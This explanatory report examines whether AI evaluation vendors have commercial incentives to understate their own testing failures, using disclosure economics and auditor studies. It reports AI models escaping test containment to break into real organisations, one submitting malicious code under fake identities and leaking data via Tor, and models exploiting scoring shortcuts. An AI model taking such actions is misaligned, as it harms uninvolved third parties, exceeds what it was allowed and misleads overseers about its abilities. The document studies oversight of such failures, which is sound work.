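# Commercial incentives of AI evaluation vendors to understate their own failures

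## How outside testing of AI models works and how a tester can fail

AI evaluation vendors are companies paid to test AI models, usually before release and usually at the request of the firm that built the model. Their main clients are labs such as Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, which develop the most capable ("frontier") models. Before releasing a new model, a lab wants to know whether it could help someone break into a computer network or make a biological weapon, and outside testing provides part of the answer. In 2026, tests by one vendor, Irregular, went wrong when models from all four labs broke into the systems of real organisations. The public learned of this in stages over seven weeks. Whether a vendor has a commercial reason to play down its own failures depends first on what it does and who can see when it fails.

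### What a lab buys

Labs also test their own models, which they know better than any outsider does. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) says outside testers guard against blind spots and self-confirmation, and make the lab's safety claims easier to trust. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), from the labs' industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, sorts outside testing by function. A tester can check whether the lab's own tests support its conclusions, study the same question with different methods, or supply expertise and staff that the lab lacks. A lab that hires a vendor because it cannot do the work itself is poorly placed to check that work.

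Labs rely on vendors for cybersecurity testing. Anthropic writes in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that outside partners offer more varied environments and scenarios than it could build alone. Irregular's account of its own platform gives a rough idea of what these vendors sell. The platform has a private library of hacking challenges, in five grades from "strawman" to "expert", and the software to run a model through them. Some challenges test whether a model can find and exploit a weakness in a program, others whether it can evade monitoring or work its way through a simulated network. Irregular writes most of them in-house, because a model may have memorised the published ones. Keeping the challenges private preserves their validity, but it also prevents outsiders from inspecting the environments in which they run.

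Many of these exercises are capture-the-flag tests. The vendor hides a random string of characters, the flag, in a simulated system. The model receives a goal, a description of the environment, instructions for its tools and a limited number of moves. The run counts as a success if the flag appears in the model's commands or output, so no expert has to judge it. The lab considers the results in its release decision and often summarises them in a system card, the document it publishes alongside a new model.

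### One cyber evaluation, from contract to result

Outside testing begins with a contract. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that labs and testers almost always negotiate these contracts one by one and keep the terms confidential, including scope, access and the right to publish. Some practical matters seem to have been loosely defined until recently. After the 2026 incidents, OpenAI (2026) said it would review how it agrees on scope with outside testers, how it assesses requests for internet access, and what it expects on isolation, monitoring, stop conditions and incident reporting.

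Next the vendor builds a scenario. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* describes one that tests whether a model could help a malicious employee of a medium-sized firm reach sensitive data in a production database. The model has to survey the firm's systems, find and use private keys, extract the data and try to avoid detection. Irregular's engineers invent the firm and its name, and normally check that no real company or website has the same name. The model's instructions contain that name and the internal network addresses where the model should find its target.

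The lab then supplies the model, often an early version that nobody outside the lab has used, with some of its protections off. OpenAI gave its cybersecurity and biosafety testers models both with and without safety mitigations so the testers could probe the underlying ability. In the tests Anthropic describes, the models kept their safety training but ran without the monitoring and classifiers (separate filters that detect and block misuse) that Anthropic usually adds at release.

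Irregular says that testing typically takes at least thousands of simulations, run on the model awaiting release and on at least one older model for comparison, with a turnaround of about 48 to 72 hours. Two other testers, Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, according to *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026). More time would let testers debug and repeat their experiments, but it would also tie up the lab's staff and could delay a release.

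Finally, someone has to read the transcripts, the step-by-step records of what the model did, because a count of captured flags does not show how the model got them. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) gives an example from METR, a non-profit that estimates the length of the tasks a model can complete, measured by how long they take humans. METR's first estimate for GPT-5.4 was about 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that some of the successes came from shortcuts in the tasks or the scoring, and without those the estimate fell to about 6 hours.

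Irregular argues that it is hard to find a run in which the model strayed onto somebody else's computer. The logs of a hacking test consist largely of hacking, so ordinary monitoring tools flag nearly everything. The company says incidents occur in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually hundreds of turns into a run. If that figure is right and runs are independent, a batch of 5,000 would have at least a 60% chance of containing no incident for even a careful reader to find.

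This is a fair defence of missing a stray run in the transcripts, but a weaker one of not knowing that the test machines could reach the internet, which could have been checked before the first run. Anthropic concedes that both companies would have found the problem sooner by checking every internet path beforehand and watching the logs live.

### Why so much rests on containment

A publicly released model has had safety training, classifiers screen what it reads and writes, and the lab can watch for misuse. A cyber evaluation deliberately removes some of these safeguards and tells the model to attack a target. The evaluation then relies on containment, the network and software limits that keep the model away from real systems. Anthropic says that testing without the usual safeguards is "safe only if the evaluation is appropriately contained", and that the safeguards on its released models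 would have blocked what its models did in the 2026 incidents.

The model's own judgement is a poor substitute for containment. The tester has typically told the model that everything it can see is part of an exercise, and such exercises normally include realistic targets, so a real server looks much like a well-made fake. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), on a failure in the institute's own testing, concludes that "good containment should not depend on the model choosing not to test its boundaries".

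A contained test can still allow some internet access. Irregular argues that realistic tests sometimes need controlled access because real attackers use the internet. AISI had left access open so that the models could download tools, while Anthropic's cyber evaluations mostly run offline. An open connection is therefore not proof of a fault, but opening one may be a fault if the lab and the tester had agreed to keep it shut, or if there was no limit on where the traffic could go. AISI now requires a positive reason for granting access. On 1 October 2026, it announced further security changes to its evaluations, with work still to do.

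### Who does the testing

Irregular, formerly called Pattern Labs, is a commercial vendor. Brundage and colleagues list METR and Apollo Research, which looks for deceptive behaviour in models, as non-profits with roughly 21 to 50 and 15 to 20 staff respectively. Government institutes are publicly funded, and AISI is a large one by the standards of the field, with more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year. AISI points out that a state body can also draw on national-security information that a private tester would not have. A lab may use all three kinds of tester at once. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, OpenAI named METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs alongside the British and American institutes as outside testers, citing its o3 model as an example. Labs also run their own tests, which can fail too. In July 2026 OpenAI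 disclosed that its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

These labels are only a partial guide to who pays a tester. OpenAI offers all its outside assessors compensation, either as direct payment or as free use of its models, though some decline it. The company says no payment depends on the result. A non-profit can therefore be part of the client-pays model, in which the party being assessed chooses and pays its assessor. Every outside tester, paid or not, needs the lab's consent to test an unreleased model, so even AISI, which has no fees to lose, could lose access.

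The tester is not always easy to identify. In the incidents Anthropic reported, Irregular had built the environment and Anthropic had written the prompt telling the model that it had no internet access. Anthropic attributed the mismatch between the prompt and the environment to a misunderstanding between itself and Irregular. An evaluator failure is a fault in the tester's own work or systems, as distinct from a fault in the model. Two parties can be responsible for the same failure, and each can blame the other.

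### Three ways to fail

The most familiar evaluator failure is a wrong result. Charnock and colleagues separate false negatives, where the tester misses a dangerous ability, from false positives, where the tester overstates the danger. Broken tasks can produce a wrong result, and so can too small a budget of tokens (the small units of text that a model processes). In one AISI evaluation that OpenAI cites, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved the model's performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at 100 million.

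The lab can catch a wrong result by comparing it with its own tests, and a second evaluator might catch it too. The public mostly can't, because published accounts often leave out the method. The lab may also check worrying results more carefully than reassuring ones, since a false alarm can delay a launch and a falsely reassuring score does not.

A leak of the client's secrets is different because the client is the victim. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, a study for the defence think tank RUSI with Google's support, sort the security risks of outside testing into seven categories, including theft of the model, accidental exposure and stolen credentials. The lab has a strong motive to check its own access records for signs of a leak, but it may not be the first to make the leak public. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in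 *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos*, relays a Bloomberg report that a handful of people in a private online chat had been using Anthropic's restricted Mythos model since the day it was announced, with help from a member who worked for an Anthropic contractor. Anthropic said that it was investigating a report of access through "one of our third-party vendor environments". The article does not identify that vendor as an evaluation firm, so the case shows how such a leak can surface but is not evidence about testers.

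A test can also harm outsiders if the model reaches the systems of an organisation that has no part in the test, known here as an affected third party. None of the seven RUSI categories, published two months before the first disclosures, describes this kind of harm. They are mostly about protecting the lab's model from people.

An affected third party could notice the problem itself, but the two organisations that Anthropic first managed to reach had not detected anything. In AISI's case, a volunteer reviewer refused malicious code that a model had submitted to a public software project. The reviewer saw a suspicious contribution backed by fake identities, but nothing marked it as a government test. AISI found out because its own security team spotted data leaving through Tor, a network that disguises where traffic comes from.

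The evidence of this third failure is therefore in the transcripts and network logs, which belong to the tester and the lab. The injured party has no contract with either and may not know it was injured. A tester could keep this failure quiet more easily than the other two.

### What counts as understating

A tester understates a failure when it withholds the failure, discloses it late, counts incidents narrowly, or describes the cause or harm more mildly than the facts warrant. Withholding is the simplest of these and the hardest to study, because researchers have no record of a failure that stays secret. Late disclosure leaves dates they can check, but it can have a good reason, such as giving an affected third party time to fix its systems before the vulnerability is publicized.

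Narrow counting is harder to spot, because every published number may be true. AISI described its own episode as a single incident, arising from one evaluation, in which models went out of bounds in 10 of 122 runs and took 19 unsanctioned actions. Readers can judge the scale because they have all of those figures. If AISI had reported only that there was one incident, its account would have been true but would have understated what happened. Mild description is the most open to argument, and the best check on it is a second account of the same events from someone with different interests.

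A tester can understate its failures without acting in bad faith. It may undercount them because its logs are poor, or describe them blandly because its lawyers prefer it, so an understated disclosure is not by itself evidence of a commercial motive. A vendor can also understate a failure to the public but not to its client, for example by telling the client everything within a day and the public nothing for weeks.

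Most writing on the independence of AI testing concerns the risk that a paid tester will flatter its client's model. Brundage and colleagues write that testers may soften critical findings because they depend on labs for future access and often for income, and that competition for contracts could reduce testing to a formality. A tester that understates its own failures is a different problem because it does so for its own benefit, although the client may also welcome the silence.

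A vendor's incentive to protect its own reputation can conflict with its incentive to flatter the client. When a model under test attacks a third party, the cause is usually partly the model's recklessness and partly a badly built test. A vendor protecting its reputation would stress the model's recklessness, while one trying to flatter the client would avoid doing so. An evaluator can also have reason to understate its failures without a paying client. AISI is publicly funded, and in August 2026 it still had an embarrassing failure to explain.

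## What economic theory predicts about a tester's silence

A tester that finds a breach in its own logs has to decide whether to tell anyone. Economists have studied choices like this since the early 1980s, mostly among salesmen and company managers, and they first concluded that hiding bad news is pointless.

### Why silence should look like a confession

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, explains the result with boxes of apples. A box holds up to 100 apples, and the seller knows the number and may keep quiet but may not lie. A seller who promises "at least six" must have exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said seven and charged more. A seller who says nothing must have an empty box. Buyers therefore assume the worst that fits the seller's words, and the seller does best by telling the whole truth. Grossman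 shows that this holds even for a monopolist who will never meet the buyer again and so has the most reason to mislead.

Economists call this process unravelling. Smith's Stanford teaching notes, *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, give the example of students whose grade averages are spread evenly between 2.0 and 4.0. If only students above 3.8 reveal their averages, an employer will guess that a silent student has about 2.9. Everyone between 2.9 and 3.8 then gains by revealing theirs. Once they do, the guess for students who are still silent drops to 2.45, so the next group reveals theirs, and so on down to the bottom.

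Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result for a salesman who can reveal or conceal facts about a product but can't misstate them. The buyer's best attitude is "extreme skepticism", and the salesman's best reply is full disclosure. Milgrom notes that this result requires the buyer to be able to tell when the salesman is holding something back.

If that condition held for AI evaluation vendors, they would report their failures without being required to. Labs and journalists would assume that a vendor with no published incident record had a terrible one, so careful vendors would publish theirs to avoid the suspicion.

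### When outsiders can't tell whether there is anything to disclose

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold facts, such as earnings forecasts, whose release would move the share price but not the company's earnings. In Dye's model, as Smith presents it, investors aren't sure whether the manager knows anything. A manager who knows nothing can't prove it, so a manager with bad news can stay silent and pass for uninformed.

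Some arithmetic shows how much this can hide. Let the value of a firm lie anywhere from 0 to 100 with equal likelihood, and let p be the chance that its manager knows nothing. An informed manager keeps quiet whenever the true value is below a cut-off T, which equals the price investors will pay for a silent firm:

T = [p × 50 + (1 − p) × (T/100) × (T/2)] ÷ [p + (1 − p) × (T/100)]

The top line combines the firms with ignorant managers, which are worth 50 on average, with the firms whose managers are hiding something, which are worth T/2 on average. If the probability p that a manager is ignorant is 0.1, informed managers hide every value below a cut-off T of about 24. The cut-off rises to about 41 when p is 0.5 and about 49 when p is 0.9. Informed managers can therefore withhold more bad news when ignorance is more likely.

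Irregular argues that stray runs are hard to find. This may well be true, but it also makes it believable that a vendor doesn't know about its own stray runs, so an outsider can learn very little from the vendor's silence.

A vendor is in one way better placed to hide bad news than Dye's managers. A manager with good news can prove it, and each one who does leaves fewer silent managers for the others to hide among. A vendor's good news is that nothing escaped, which it can't prove without opening its private environments and logs to someone else. Suppose 10 vendors in 100 have had a breach and five of them know it. If those five disclose, five of the 95 silent vendors have a breach they haven't found, so an outsider should put the chance of a breach at any silent vendor at about 5%. If nobody discloses, the chance is 10%. Disclosing a breach therefore raises an outsider's estimate for that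 vendor from between 5% and 10% to 100%.

Vendors also influence how much they know about their own failures. *Covert learning and disclosure* (2023) studies a sender who privately chooses how much to learn before deciding what to reveal. A vendor that keeps few logs will rarely know of any failures to disclose, and outsiders can't distinguish it from a vendor that had none.

Grossman noted another gap in a footnote. The theorem holds when buyers can ask about specific facts, but a house has so many possible defects that a buyer may not know what to ask. Before July 2026, few people would have thought to ask a vendor whether its tests had attacked a third party, and even Hurel and colleagues had left that risk off their list.

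After those disclosures, people did know what to ask. Martin (2026), in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*, reported on 7 August that Irregular had declined to say whether the same flaw had affected clients other than Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. Its spokesperson said an investigation was still going on. A reader who applied Grossman's rule would have concluded, correctly, that at least one more client was affected. Google's case became public in September, and Constantin (2026), in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, reports that Irregular says it had told all four labs in late July. The refusal is weak evidence of a commercial motive, though, because Irregular would have given the same answer if it owed Google a duty of confidence.

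### When speaking is costly

Grossman acknowledges that the result fails if disclosure is costly. Smith's notes give the version later economists worked out. With a disclosure cost of c, firms disclose only if their value is above a threshold T, where T − c equals the average value of the firms below T. On the same scale of 0 to 100, a cost of 10 silences every firm worth less than 20. Investors then value a silent firm at 10, and a firm worth 20 nets 10 whether or not it discloses. *Random Disclosure Costs* (2026) adds that a cost prevents full disclosure only if it outweighs what at least some firms would gain by disclosing.

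A vendor that discloses its failures can still understate them. In a second version of Milgrom's game, the buyer can absorb only a few facts, and the salesman picks the most favourable ones. A sceptical buyer assumes that anything left out is no better than the worst item reported. Most readers of a short company statement don't make that assumption, so a vendor can make its record look better by counting failures narrowly.

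Grossman's remedy for quality that a seller can't demonstrate was a warranty. A seller can promise to pay if the product breaks down, and one who refuses looks suspicious. An evaluation vendor could likewise promise to compensate any organisation that its tests harm. But a warranty works only if people can see the breakdown, and an organisation harmed by a test may never notice the harm.

### When reputation keeps an assessor honest

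Most of the models so far describe a single encounter, but a vendor wants to be hired again. The standard argument is that sellers keep quality high to protect their future profits. *Product Quality with Information Dissemination and Switching Costs* (Rasmusen, 1989) traces this argument to Klein and Leffler (1981). Credit rating agencies, which grade the riskiness of debt and usually charge the issuer, made the same argument when critics blamed them for the 2008 financial crisis. They said lax ratings would have been too dangerous to their reputation.

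*Rating the raters* (Mathis, McAndrews and Rochet, 2009) tested that claim in a formal model and found that reputation disciplines a rating agency only if a large enough share of its income comes from something other than rating complex products. In the model, when complex products become a major source of income, there is always some probability that the agency is too lax, and once its reputation is good enough, it always inflates ratings.

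The equivalent for an AI evaluation vendor would be other business that a scandal could damage, such as ordinary security work for banks. A vendor that earns almost all its revenue from testing frontier models for a handful of labs is less disciplined by the risk of losing other business.

In Cole and Cooley's model in *Rating Agencies*, by contrast, reputation keeps ratings sound even though issuers pay for them. The one distortion that always remains is that whoever buys a rating can choose not to reveal it. This exception is important for AI evaluation because the lab that buys an evaluation usually also has a say in what the public learns about it.

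Whether a tester discloses its own failures depends heavily on whether anyone can check. Elamin's *Believe Only What You See* models a rating agency in a repeated game. If nobody can ever verify the agency's ratings, there is no equilibrium (no stable pattern of behaviour) in which it reveals what it knows. If there is any chance of verification, a patient enough agency reveals everything. Investors can eventually check bond ratings because defaults are public. The evidence of an escaped test run sits in private logs, so it is closer to the case where nobody can verify.

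*The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2012) finds that two competing rating agencies can serve investors worse than one, because issuers shop around for the better grade. It also predicts that agencies understate risk more in booms than in recessions. According to the paper's 2009 draft, inflated ratings are more likely when more investors take ratings at face value and when an agency expects less damage to its reputation. *Ratings Quality over the Business Cycle* (Bar-Isaac and Shapiro) likewise treats the value of a reputation as changing with fee income and competition for skilled analysts. AI testing in 2026 was a boom market by any of these measures. By the same logic, labs could shop for discreet vendors, and a vendor known for publicising its clients' accidents would lose work to a quieter one.

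One remedy Bolton and colleagues propose is to pay the agency before it gives its rating and require every rating to be published. OpenAI's policy that no payment to an assessor depends on the result resembles the first part of this remedy, but it does little about silence without compulsory publication.

All these models concern flattering grades for a client's product. A vendor's own breach is different because the vendor has two audiences, the labs and the public. Labs pay the vendor, hold some of the records and can ask exact questions, so it has good reason to tell them quickly. The public has none of those advantages. Theory therefore predicts that a vendor will be open with its client but reluctant to tell anyone else, so a prompt private report to a lab is poor evidence that the vendor would have gone public.

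Models built specifically for AI testing are still mostly inconclusive. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) simulates what happens when evaluators have a business interest in the results. Market concentration rose by 0.041 on a standard index when the simulation used simple rules, but fell by 0.029 when it used language models. The increase could easily be due to chance, and the decrease rests on a sample of two.

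### A worked example

Economic models of ratings mostly leave out a vendor's clients, who are best placed to expose it. The small example below includes them. Its numbers are invented, and only their relative sizes matter.

In a simple model, a vendor discovers that one of its tests reached a real company. If it tells the public, it loses 10 through lower sales and embarrassment. If it stays quiet and someone else reveals the incident, it loses 30, because it looks both careless and secretive. If it stays quiet and nobody reveals the incident, it loses nothing. When the chance of exposure is q, the expected loss from silence is 30q, so the vendor discloses only if 30q is more than 10, meaning q is above one third.

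Suppose the vendor has one affected client, which will reveal the failure with probability 0.2. Silence then costs the vendor 6 on average and disclosure costs 10, so the vendor keeps quiet.

If the vendor instead has four affected clients, each of which independently speaks up with probability 0.2, the chance that all four keep quiet is 0.8⁴, or about 0.41, so the chance of exposure is 0.59. The expected cost of silence rises to 17.7, and the vendor discloses even though it is no more honest than before. Two clients would have been just enough to make it disclose, with a 0.36 chance of exposure and an expected cost of 10.8.

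If the vendor's contract makes it lose another 10 for speaking without permission, disclosure costs 20, which is more than 17.7, and the vendor stays silent again. It would then need a fifth independent client before disclosure paid off. The penalty needn't be in writing, since expecting to lose the next contract has the same effect. What testers' contracts actually provide is a separate question.

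The weakest assumption is that the labs decide independently. Their lawyers have similar instincts, they face the same regulators, and they may talk to each other. If all four always make the same choice, the vendor in effect has one client again, so the chance of exposure is 0.2 and silence is cheaper even without the contract penalty. If the labs sometimes act together and otherwise decide independently, then without the penalty the vendor prefers silence once the probability that they act together is above roughly two thirds.

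Outsiders can change the result too. *Reputation, Risk, and Visibility* (2025) writes the chance that a security failure becomes visible as κ + (1 − κ)δ, where κ is the share of failures that the law makes public and δ is the chance that researchers, journalists or customers reveal any of the rest. If δ is 0.2, as with the single client, a legal duty that made just over one in six failures public would raise the total chance above one third, and the vendor would do better to disclose the failure first.

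The example assumes the vendor decides only once whether to disclose, and Elamin's result suggests that this makes it too pessimistic about disclosure. A vendor that expects to be in business for decades, and whose secrets might come out at any time, could find disclosure worthwhile at a much lower chance of exposure, though a start-up that needs its next contract might not.

It also leaves out delay. Smith's notes mention research in which a firm that expects news to become public later has a reason to wait, and *Dynamic Disclosure with(out) Timestamps* (2026) finds that a sender may hold back even good evidence when the audience can't see how old it is. Waiting lets the vendor see whether any client speaks up about the failure. If one does, the vendor can make its own disclosure within hours and still appear cooperative, as long as nobody asks how long it has known about the failure.

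A more general reason for caution about these predictions is that managers disclose bad news quite often, and Smith cites research by Bertomeu, Marinovic and Ma finding that the standard models can't explain how often. Some managers may want a reputation for candour, and others fear lawsuits if they disclose late. A vendor could have either motive.

### Where lab and vendor agree, and where they fall out

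The example assumes, without explanation, that each client has only a 0.2 chance of speaking. A lab whose model has broken into a third party's systems faces possible legal claims, questions from regulators and perhaps a delayed release. The vendor faces questions about its containment. Both can avoid these problems by keeping the break-in quiet, and neither has to ask the other to do so.

Labs may also stay silent to avoid spurring on their competitors. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (2026) models a lab that can publish proof of a hazard but knows that rivals may take the warning as a sign of progress and speed up their own work. The lab may therefore withhold the warning. When the model adds a confidential reporting channel, some of the advanced labs use it instead of warning the public. A real lab in this position might well report an incident to a government institute but not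 to the public.

The lab and the vendor share this interest only while the incident is secret. Once it is public, people will look for a cause, and the lab would rather it were a badly isolated test environment than a reckless model. The vendor would prefer the reverse, or at least a shared error. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of dilemmas for testing AI models, includes an invented case with much the same structure. Two payment firms discover that someone has tampered with a ledger they share. If both report it, both pay fines but appear to have acted responsibly. If only one does, the public associates that firm with the breach and the other gains its customers, so each would like the other to report first.

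The lab or vendor that speaks first about a failure can benefit by giving the first account of its cause. The lab is in the stronger position because it can find another vendor more easily than the vendor can find another frontier lab, so a vendor has to be very tactful when it disputes its client's account. Anthropic's word for what went wrong, "misunderstanding", suits both companies, though it may also be accurate.

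Once one client discloses a fault, others can quickly follow. *Industry-Wide Disclosure Dynamics* (Dye and Sridharan, 1995) describes how other banks announced their own figures after Citibank reported the level of default on its loans to developing countries. Other waste companies did the same after Chambers Development wrote off costs. If one fault affects several of a vendor's clients and their decisions to disclose move together, the vendor should expect a long silence or a burst of disclosures, with little in between.

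### The opposite hypothesis

The argument so far assumes that an incident is bad for the vendor's business, which isn't obvious. A vendor like Irregular sells protection from dangerous models, and a model breaking into a real company shows potential customers that the danger exists more vividly than any report on a simulated attack. On this view, the vendor should want to publicize the incident, and the risk is that it will exaggerate. The lab may not mind much either, if the incident makes its model look powerful.

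The weakness of this hypothesis is that the same incident also shows the vendor failed to contain the model. A dramatic account benefits the vendor only if the audience blames the model and overlooks the test. It would be more useful to a competitor, or to a vendor commenting on somebody else's accident. Still, a vendor could have both interests at once, and publicize what models can do while saying little about its own network settings.

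A third possibility is that commercial interest explains very little, and the vendor speaks once it has established the facts and warned the people affected. The vendor would act differently under each of the three possibilities, so its behavior can help tell them apart, at least roughly.

| Evidence | Vendor gains from quiet | Vendor gains from drama | Commercial interest matters little |
|---|---|---|---|
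| First public statement | After a client or reporter has spoken | Before its clients, or together with them | Once it has warned those affected, whoever else has spoken |
| Number of incidents | One "issue", without totals | Every case, including doubtful ones | Totals, with the number of runs checked |
| Harm | Milder than the affected third parties describe | Worse than they describe | Close to their account |
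| Cause | A technical fault or a shared error | The model's abilities and behaviour | The vendor's own mistakes, stated plainly |
| Effect of more affected clients | Earlier disclosure, unless contracts or common interests prevent it | Little effect | More time, because there is more to investigate |

Some of these rows are more useful than others. A vendor that gains from drama and one that gains from quiet would both play down their own mistakes, so a bland account of the cause doesn't distinguish them. Late disclosure fits the first column, but it also fits the third if the investigation was slow, and it fits a vendor whose clients wouldn't let it speak when it wanted to. Timing is more informative when someone outside the company can date both the discovery and the warning to those affected. The strongest evidence would be a damaging fact about its own work that the vendor published unprompted,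 when no client or journalist could have revealed it, because a vendor protecting its sales would have had good reason to omit it.

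## What studies of paid auditors in other industries found

Models of disclosure suggest which way a tester's incentives run, but they can't show how strong they are in practice. That is hard to measure because usually only the auditor knows the true result. Researchers in the Indian state of Gujarat got around this by sending a second team to take the same measurements shortly after the auditor's visit.

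### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Since 1996, Gujarat has required many of its most polluting factories to file a yearly environmental audit with the state regulator. The factory chooses and pays the auditor, who visits three times a year, samples the air and waste water, and reports the readings. The High Court, which created the scheme, included some safeguards. Audit teams need recertification every two years, an audit firm can't serve the same plant for more than three years running, and the regulator can strike off an auditor who files false readings.

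*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) showed that the safeguards did not work. Plants paid an average of 24,000 rupees (about $480) for an audit. Most were textile plants, where a proper audit would have cost about 40,000 rupees. At the price they were paid, many auditors presumably did not take all the samples.

For particulates, a form of air pollution, auditors reported that 7% of plants were over the legal limit, but the second team found that 59% were. The auditors' invented figures tended to be just under the limit. About 73% of their readings fell between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself, compared with 19% of the second team's. A plant that barely complies probably attracts less attention than one with very low readings. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings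 as compliant.

The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers and the regulator randomly assigned 233 of them to new rules for 2009 and 2010 and left the other 240 under the old ones.

| | Usual arrangement | Reformed arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of auditor | The plant chooses | Researchers assign an auditor at random |
| Payment | The plant pays whatever price it can negotiate | A central pool pays a flat 45,000 rupees, enough for the work and a small profit |
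| Checks | Very little oversight | Engineering colleges re-measure a random 20% of readings, unannounced |
| Reward for accuracy | None | From the second year, the pool pays 52,500 rupees to the more accurate half of auditors, 40,000 to the next quarter and 35,000 to the least accurate quarter |

Under the new rules, false reports of compliance fell by about 80%, from 29% of readings to roughly 5%. Some auditors worked under both sets of rules at once, and the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant at a plant under the new rules than at one under the old rules. So the improvement didn't come from replacing bad auditors with good ones, or from auditors having more money, since the extra income would have helped them at both kinds of plant.

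About six months after the last audits, the reformed plants were also polluting less than the others, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of this gap, which shrinks to 0.11 when the researchers cap the top 1% of readings. Nearly all of the reduction came from the worst polluters, and the share of readings within the limit barely changed. Honest reports seem to have changed behaviour only where the regulator was likely to act on them. The regulator threatened closure or had utilities cut off in more than 70% of cases where a reading was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% where it was less than one and a half times the limit.

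The experiment can't separate the effects of the reform's parts, because every reformed plant got all of them. Duflo and colleagues had too few plants to test each part separately, and they doubted that some parts would have much effect alone. An auditor who was paid more but not checked could keep the money and go on inventing figures. An auditor who was checked but still hired by the plant would benefit from being known as lenient. Auditors who were randomly assigned but paid the old price couldn't afford to take the measurements.

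Evidence on the separate effects is limited. After allowing for the existing trend, reported pollution at the reformed plants jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, when the accuracy bonus began. This is weaker evidence than the main result because something else could have changed at the new year. Tentative evidence also suggests that auditors reported more accurately at ordinary plants once they learned that someone might re-check those plants too.

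The trial lasted only two years, and the researchers acknowledge that the re-checkers might eventually have started colluding with the auditors. They also think assignments longer than a year may suit work where the auditor first has to learn a client's books. Testers similarly need time to learn a frontier model before they can evaluate it. Paying AI testers from a pool would raise other problems, including who would fund and run it.

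### Competition among auditors

A client may be able to pressure its auditor by threatening to leave. Two observational studies, one of vehicle emissions tests and one of credit ratings, suggest that this pressure increases when clients have more auditors to choose from.

In New York State, private garages test whether cars' emissions systems work. The state sets the price at $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere, so garages can't attract customers by charging less, but they can by passing cars that should fail. A driver whose car failed was 11% less likely to return the next year, and a regular customer can be worth far more in repairs than in test fees.

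*Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) examined 28 million vehicle tests at 11,423 facilities from 2007 to 2010, comparing pass rates by the number of rivals within 0.2 miles of each facility. Each extra rival raised the chance of a pass by 0.07 percentage points. Since only 7% of cars fail, about one in every hundred cars that would otherwise have failed passed because of the extra rival. Controlling for mileage, model, age and neighbourhood made the estimate slightly larger. The first rival had about three times the average effect, and pass rates kept rising up to about the sixth.

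Garages with many competitors nearby might differ in other ways, so the researchers looked for patterns that only competition for customers would explain. Facilities that tested only their own organisation's fleet had no customers to lose, and their pass rates didn't rise when other facilities were nearby. Pass rates also didn't rise for luxury cars, whose owners were less likely to switch garages.

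The best check compared older cars with newer ones, which were harder to pass falsely. Mechanics can cheat by erasing a car's stored fault codes, but this also resets the indicators that show whether the car has had time to check itself. The test allowed two unset indicators on cars from 2000 or earlier but only one on newer cars. The competition effect appeared in the older cars and almost disappeared in the newer ones. It is hard to think of an innocent difference between neighbourhoods that would produce this pattern.

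New garages responded to nearby rivals much more strongly than established garages did, but they were stricter when they had no rivals nearby. Most AI evaluation vendors are also young and may face similar pressure to win clients quickly.

The effect of each rival is small compared with the amount of cheating that seems to happen anyway. Bennett and colleagues cite earlier studies from California, Mexico and New York estimating that 20% to 50% of cars that should fail pass fraudulently. The estimates aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that competition worsens the problem and that limiting competition wouldn't eliminate it.

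Credit rating is a more concentrated industry. Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P) long dominated the rating of American corporate bonds, with the issuer paying. Fitch's share of ratings in the median industry then grew from less than a tenth in 1997 to about a third in 2007, and it grew faster in some industries than in others. *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) used these differences to study what happened to the two older agencies' ratings between 1995 and 2006.

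The older agencies' ratings rose where Fitch gained market share. An increase of 14 percentage points in Fitch's share (one standard deviation) was associated with a rating one step higher for about one firm in five, or one in nine with more controls. The ratings also became less informative. Firms that S&P rated as speculative were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as those it rated investment grade where Fitch's share was low, but only 2.2 times as likely where it was high.

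Becker and Milbourn think the most likely reason is that competition reduced the future profits from a good reputation, so agencies had less reason to protect theirs. They largely rule out the explanation that issuers were shopping for the most lenient agency, because Moody's and S&P rated almost every public corporate bond whether or not the issuer paid. This matters for AI testing because it means competition can lower standards even when clients can't easily shop for the result they want.

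The causal claim is less secure than the one about garages because Fitch chose where to expand, and the industries it chose may have differed in ways that also affected ratings. Becker and Milbourn tried to address this by predicting Fitch's later share from its 1995 share, but Bae, Kang and Wang (2015) considered the problem serious enough to re-examine the result in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*

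Competition has had different effects in other rating markets. Becker and Milbourn cite one study in which the arrival of a second agency improved the quality of insurance companies' ratings, and another in which competition had good effects among equity analysts. Investors pay those analysts indirectly, and the analysts' short-term forecasts soon turn out right or wrong. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality* finds that S&P's and Moody's ratings of government debt rose after Fitch gained market share but fell after DBRS, a smaller agency, gained share. It also finds that pressure from regulators weakened the tendency to inflate ratings.

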